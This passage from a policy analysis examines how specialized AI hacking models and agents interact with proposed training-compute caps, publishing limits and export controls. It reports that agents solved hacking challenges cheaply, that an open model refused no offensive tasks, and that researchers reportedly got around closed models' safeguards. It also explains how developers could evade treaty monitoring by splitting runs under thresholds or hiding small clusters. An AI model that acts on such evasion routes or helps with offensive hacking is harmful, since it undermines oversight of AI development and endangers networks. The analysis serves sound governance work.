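Antares is also an exception to the pattern that small specialists depend on a base model above the strictest cap. If IBM trained the 3-billion-parameter Granite on as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3, the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, under the 10^24 limit. A developer could then legally train such a model from scratch, unless it needed a larger model to write the training examples. Antares is therefore evidence that developers could still train a model with a narrow search skill under a strict cap, though finding likely files falls far short of being able to break into a system.

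Investors expect governments to buy offensive tools too. Twenty, an American startup building AI for cyber warfare, reached a valuation of $1 billion in June (Edwards, 2026, *Cyber Warfare Startup Twenty Raises $100M in Series B Funding Round*). A state without its own specialists could eventually buy expertise from companies like this, if export rules allowed it.

### How far the expertise barrier has moved

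Criminals and amateurs have neither private data nor experts, so AI matters to them mainly if it can replace the experts. RAND, an American research organization, tested this for AISI in a randomized trial between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND gave 157 people three end-to-end chains of hacking challenges. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. (Jair Aguirre of RAND is not the Aguirre who proposed a compute cap.)

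The chatbots helped little. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. If about half of the participants were novices, each group had around 40 of them, and a difference of up to about 20 points could be chance. The trial therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit for novices. They gained most on the first questions in a chain, which the RAND team interprets as AI helping them get started more than helping them carry out the attack. Half of the people with AI had requests refused.

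In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models and simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People given eight hours and a chatbot had failed at the harder ones. A person had to step in only when a command got stuck.

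The second study used better models and also let them run commands themselves, so it can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. RAND's researchers also operated the agents, and a real novice might have trouble installing the software or noticing a stuck command. But the difference is too large for these details to explain. For known weaknesses on unguarded machines, the barrier has moved from hacking skill to the ability to install a program. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, since puzzles without them no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

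Results from a contest on the training site Hack The Box, described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, support the same conclusion. About 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Teams chose whether to compete with AI agents, so skilled people may have been more likely to use them.

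For an unskilled attacker, a strong general agent is much more practical than a specialized model. Training a specialized model still requires someone to build environments and notice when the scoring is wrong, and RAND did not test either skill. Refusals remain an obstacle with closed models, but less so with open ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

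### The case for defenders training attacking agents

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue that defenders should train attacking agents before attackers do. They reason that until now, a tailored attack took so much skilled labor that criminals reserved it for valuable targets, and most organizations needed protection only against generic attacks. An agent that can cheaply try thousands of targets makes tailored attacks profitable even if most fail. Safeguards on closed models don't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model or trains one, so defenders need to build such agents to learn what they can do.

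They propose tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained in cyber ranges instead of agents that follow a fixed procedure written by experts. They also propose three controls. Developers would test each version of an attacking agent and use the results to decide who may use it and where. The agent would run only in isolated ranges that log everything it does. Developers would then use its discoveries to train separate defensive agents, which find and repair flaws but don't attack, and would release only those.

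Zhuo, Ding and colleagues respond to the objection that criminals may not adopt unreliable AI tools by noting that earlier attack tools were also unreliable at first and still made money. RAND's second study supports them, since agents have quickly become more reliable. The more serious difficulty is that, if records of complex attacks are as hard to obtain as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues say, a defender who trains an attacking agent in a realistic range will create the data that other attackers lack. Keeping that data secret is hard even for a classified project. The Expedition Cloud files apparently reached the public because malware had infected a developer's personal computer.

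The plan to release only defensive agents also depends on separating the skill of finding flaws from the skill of exploiting them. A defensive agent that learned to find flaws by training on an attacker's records could also become better at exploiting them, as GLM-5.3 did. Anyone could also retrain the agent if its developer published the parameters.

People who release open models similarly argue that defenders benefit most from wide access. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, points out that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and thinks a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. A software company with its own engineers can put an attacking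 agent to work immediately, but a hospital that takes months to install patches gains little from learning about more flaws.

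## What a training-compute cap could still control

A cap on training compute limits only how large a new model can be and how much further anyone can train an existing one, not access to data, practice networks or expertise. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives two conditions for such a limit to work. Dangerous models must need large clusters of chips that inspectors can monitor, and models trained below the limit must be harmless. Barnett, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, was thinking of superintelligence, but the same conditions can be used to judge how much a cap would do about hacking.

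### Whether security training needs a large cluster

Security training on top of an existing model doesn't need a large cluster. Outflank trained its malware-writing model on eight H100s, and Normann and colleagues did their reinforcement learning on four. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Either project would fit within that limit, so inspectors wouldn't see it.

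Hidden clusters well above that size are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot facilities of about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that stands out on such a small building. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, and they would reach Scher and colleagues' post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 12 days at the speed that paper assumes. A state would first have to keep the chips off the treaty's register. That seems possible because Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain untraced after more work.

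Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a few chips can run it afterwards. Barnett's condition about large clusters therefore holds for pretraining a strong base model but not for the security training that turns it into a specialist.

Memory limits the small clusters more than compute does. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so someone could run such a model without monitoring. Retraining it is harder because it takes several times as much memory. Yang and colleagues used 256 chips to retrain all of Qwen 3.5. The draft treaty would require a project like theirs to use a monitored facility, even though theirs probably used too little compute to need approval. A developer could avoid the facility by training a smaller model, or an adapter for a large one, on 16 chips.

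### What the strictest limits would permit

The table converts the three limits in Scher and colleagues' draft into chip time, at 10^15 operations a second for each H100, and into rental cost at $4.50 an hour.

| Training compute | H100-hours | Time on 16 H100s | Rental cost | Draft treaty's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 2,800 | 7 days | $13,000 | Any run above this needs approval |
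| 10^23 FLOP | 28,000 | 73 days | $126,000 | No further training of an existing model above this |
| 10^24 FLOP | 280,000 | 2 years | $1.3 million | No training at all above this |

The security runs that small teams have published all used less than 10^22 FLOP, or probably did, so a developer could repeat any of them without telling anyone. The limits also apply to each run rather than each model. On a plain reading, a developer could train a model to write exploits in one run and to move through networks in the next, keep both runs just under 10^22 FLOP, and never need approval. Inspectors would have to decide when a series of runs counts as one, and the draft's definition doesn't settle that.

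A developer could also break the treaty by running 16 chips for more than a week on one unreported training run, and nobody would be monitoring those chips.

The draft treaty does better against large budgets. OpenAI's researchers imagined a budget of $1 million, which would buy more than twice the compute that the post-training limit allows, even if the chips ran at a third of the speed in the table. Spending it on 16 chips would take 19 months, so anyone who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger cluster, which the treaty would place under monitoring. The draft could therefore stop an adversary with that much money, but not a team that spends a few thousand dollars.

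Inspectors would be most likely to notice a hacking model if its training run used between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The developer would have to hand over all its training code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. They would see thousands of exploit records, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. A military program would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read its attack data, so it would have a strong reason to stay below 10^22 FLOP or hide the run.

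The caps at 10^27 FLOP would barely affect specialized models. Aguirre's cap would count the base model's compute toward the total, but the base models in the published studies took less than a hundredth of the cap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues requires a license for modifications that make a model more capable, however much compute they use. That rule would apply directly to specialization, but regulators could enforce it only if they learned about the modification.

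### Holding back the next base models

A training-compute cap would affect hacking mainly by holding back the next generation of base models, since it can't remove the open-weight models already in circulation. Barnett points out that nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone, even when its developer cooperates.

The rule of thumb for training compute shows how much it would hold back. A developer who trained a new model on as many tokens as GLM-5 under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could use at most

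10^24 ÷ (6 × 28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6 billion parameters per token,

against GLM-5's 40 billion, with nothing left for reinforcement learning. With current methods, nobody could legally train a successor to GLM-5 from scratch. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow about 140 times GLM-5's estimated compute, so it would leave the developers of open-weight models plenty of room to continue.

If hacking skill follows general capability, attackers who depend on open weights would be stuck with roughly the base models they had when the cap took effect. Defenders could keep fixing flaws with the best existing models, which the draft would still let them use. But security training could still improve the old models, and a company could still release the weights of a strong model it had trained before the cap.

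### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The time until a model of some fixed ability fits under a limit is

years = ln(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ ln(yearly factor).

| Compute needed today | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough, at 3 times a year | At 60 times a year | Until 10^22 FLOP is enough, at 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
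|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 FLOP (GLM-5, estimated) | 1.8 years | 6 months | 6 years | 1.6 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 years | 1.7 years | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The columns for 10^22 FLOP matter most, because 16 unmonitored chips can do that much in a week. At the slow rate, a model like GLM-5 would stay out of reach of such a cluster for about six years, which is a useful delay. At the fast rate, it would stay out of reach for less than two years, which is almost no delay. The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher's work on how quickly developers catch up with an existing model, which is what most attackers would be doing. Neither estimate is specific to hacking.

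The size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks at the same rate. To protect as well as a 16-chip limit does today, the draft's limit would have to fall to about five chips after a year of threefold progress, and to less than one chip after three years. Scher and colleagues accept that governments might be unable to monitor consumer computers, and think governments shouldn't try. They would instead ban research that makes general AI training much more efficient. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

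The research ban has a gap that matters for hacking because it exempts work on specific applications that doesn't advance general ability. The draft encourages such work, with examples including medical diagnosis and robotics, but a better practice environment for hacking could also qualify. The treaty's research office would have to decide whether that environment also taught general programming skill, which studies of specialized models haven't settled.

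Critics of compute thresholds expected problems like these. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so regulators overestimate how well they can predict a model's abilities from its scale. Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos (2025) examined ways to gain ability without much training compute, including fine-tuning, reusing existing models and running a model for longer. Developers of security models use all three. Hooker's criticism is strongest for narrow skills such as finding flawed files, where Cisco's 350-million-parameter model beat one with 31 billion parameters. It is weaker for attacks on whole networks, which only large general models have completed in published tests.

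### Whether a cap on superintelligence has to stop hacking

Defenders of a cap can reply that it was never meant to control hacking. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous, but it doesn't meet that definition unless the break-ins could add up to a catastrophe. On this view, specialized security models show that a cap isn't enough to protect computer networks, but they don't show that it fails to prevent superintelligence.

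It would be unfair to reject a treaty on superintelligence because it leaves hacking by specialized models to other laws, but the treaty itself depends on secure computers. Scher and colleagues write that current technology probably has security flaws that would let chip owners get around remote monitoring. A state trying to evade the cap could use a specialized security model, which the cap would not restrict, to look for such flaws or to steal another country's model weights. Barnett considers covert theft of a dangerous model's weights as serious as publishing them.

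Scher and colleagues' proposal reduces this risk because it relies on inspectors with physical access and on tamper-proof cameras until better technology exists. Inspectors can see whether a building's chips are running even if the monitoring software has a flaw. The risk would grow if governments later replaced inspectors with remote monitoring to save money.

### A lower limit for security models

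A government could set a much lower compute limit for one dangerous subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a precedent in air pollution law. Under one program of the US Clean Air Act, chemical plants and some other facilities need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, while the threshold for all others is 250 tons. The 2023 US order on AI, since revoked, similarly set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequence data. Ansari credits the order with showing that a government can administer such reporting, but nobody tested it against developers who wanted to hide their runs.

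An equivalent threshold for hacking would have to be far lower. PrivEsc-LLM's reinforcement learning took at most about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or two days on one H100. A threshold low enough to cover such a project would also cover anyone who fine-tuned a programming model over a weekend. The training data for the two looks similar, so a hacking project is much harder to recognize than a chemical plant.

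The threshold would place a heavy burden on defenders because it would cover university teams' models, Cisco's tool for finding flawed files, and Lbath and colleagues' models for repairing them. All of these train on much the same material as an attacker's model would. A criminal with a rented chip would train without the permits that these groups would apply for.

Regulators could instead base the rule on what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes treating any complete run of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, as a sign that a model has crossed a line. No model released before 2026 had finished it, so the line would be easy to recognize and hard to dispute. Under the proposal, the rule must also fix how much compute a model may use in the test, since a model that fails with little compute might succeed with more.

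A capability test is a better measure of danger than FLOP, and it would not restrict most defenders because their models would pass. Today's specialized models would also pass, so the test would miss them. PrivEsc-LLM, for example, attacks one machine and cannot complete an attack on a network. The test also requires the developer to hand over the model, which a secret program wouldn't do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* presents its threshold as a minimum for setting and checking safety rules, not as a rule for deciding releases.

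### Rules for people who modify models

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Outflank's base model took about 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, over 150 times what Outflank used. Yang and colleagues would have needed over a hundred times more compute than they probably used to reach the threshold for their model.

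The rule would therefore cover almost no specialized security models and would place almost no burden on defenders. This suits its purpose of keeping the many small companies that adapt models from taking on duties meant for the companies that train them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also argues that rules should treat modified models separately to keep burdens in proportion. Because specialized models use little compute, a rule that covered them would have to give up this goal, at least for hacking.

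### Limits on publishing model weights

Controls on publishing would apply at the point when a general model becomes available for anyone to use as a base for security training. A government can easily see that a company in its territory has published a model. But it has to act before publication because a release is permanent, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes.

The United States couldn't do this alone. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for security and control as well as openness in a July speech. Webster takes this as a sign that the Chinese government wants both and hasn't yet decided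 how to balance them.

American policy has mostly exempted open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review doesn't cover open-weight models from American companies. A January 2025 rule put export controls on the weights of some closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that it excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration doesn't enforce that rule. Officials have since suggested restrictions on Chinese open models because they suspect Chinese developers of distilling American models. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations signed a letter against broad limits.

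Limits on publishing model weights would considerably hurt defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to defend itself during a breach, and a company that can't send its code to an outside provider may need a model it can run itself. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who was downloading them, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Publishing limits also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

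Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against a ban but argues that developers of open models, like all developers, should reduce foreseeable risks before release. For hacking, a developer would have to remove some of the model's security skill as well as train it to refuse, since anyone can cheaply undo the refusal training.

### Export controls on models and hacking tools

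The United States tried export controls on two closed models in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, allowing users to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. The Commerce Department then required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

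Much of the harm fell on defenders. American organizations that protect critical infrastructure were among those who lost access, and the department waited two weeks before letting selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It ended the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. A control that covers every foreigner is hard to apply to an online service, and companies may find it cheaper to withdraw the service than to comply.

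The legal basis was also weak. Three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had found that using software remotely, without receiving the software or its code, is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer has sued. Mayer Brown warns that the department's reasoning could extend to any cloud tool that finds software vulnerabilities, including tools that security teams use every day.

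Such controls could affect specialized models by preventing foreign developers from distilling the strongest closed models. But Normann and colleagues' open-weight teacher almost never failed, so developers have little need for those models when training narrow skills. A ban on access would matter more for long attacks, where the best closed models are still well ahead.

An older set of controls covers hacking tools themselves. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 states to coordinate export controls, added systems that create and operate intrusion software to its control list. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing exploits across borders, and members later exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. A company that sold a finished attack model abroad might need a license under these rules. But the controls exempt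 software that is already public, China is not a member, and a state that trains a model for its own use exports nothing. The controls might help detect commercial sales, but not training.

### Controls on security data

Because security training depends heavily on its examples, a government might try to control the examples instead of compute. One approach is to make a general model worse at hacking before releasing it. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) tested a method for suppressing a model's knowledge of a chosen subject and measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. The method removed less of the model's knowledge of hacking than of biology or chemistry. This may be because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, so a developer can't suppress one without damaging the other.

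The evidence for that explanation is weak. When the researchers compared questions that the model had originally answered about equally well, hacking and biology responded similarly, and chemistry differed. Much of the gap between hacking and biology had arisen because the model knew less about hacking to begin with. The researchers still needed to measure how much programming ability a model loses along with its hacking knowledge. If the overlap is as large as they suspect, removing a model's hacking skill would also make it worse at finding and repairing bugs, which would hurt defenders every day.

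Restricting the training examples would be no easier. CTF-Dojo's small training set came from puzzles in a public teaching archive. If a government closed such archives, students and small security teams would lose their main practice material, while anyone who had already copied the archives could keep using them. Violations would also be hard to detect, since a few hundred text files look like any others.

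Governments could do more by restricting access to the data that is still scarce, the logs of whole attacks on realistic networks. The agencies and companies that hold these logs mostly keep them private already, so requiring better security for them would have little effect on ordinary defenders. Withholding datasets that their owners mean to publish, such as those from DARPA's program for training network defenders, would do more harm. The DARPA datasets probably include simulated attacks, and university teams without realistic networks of their own would have few other ways to train a defending model.
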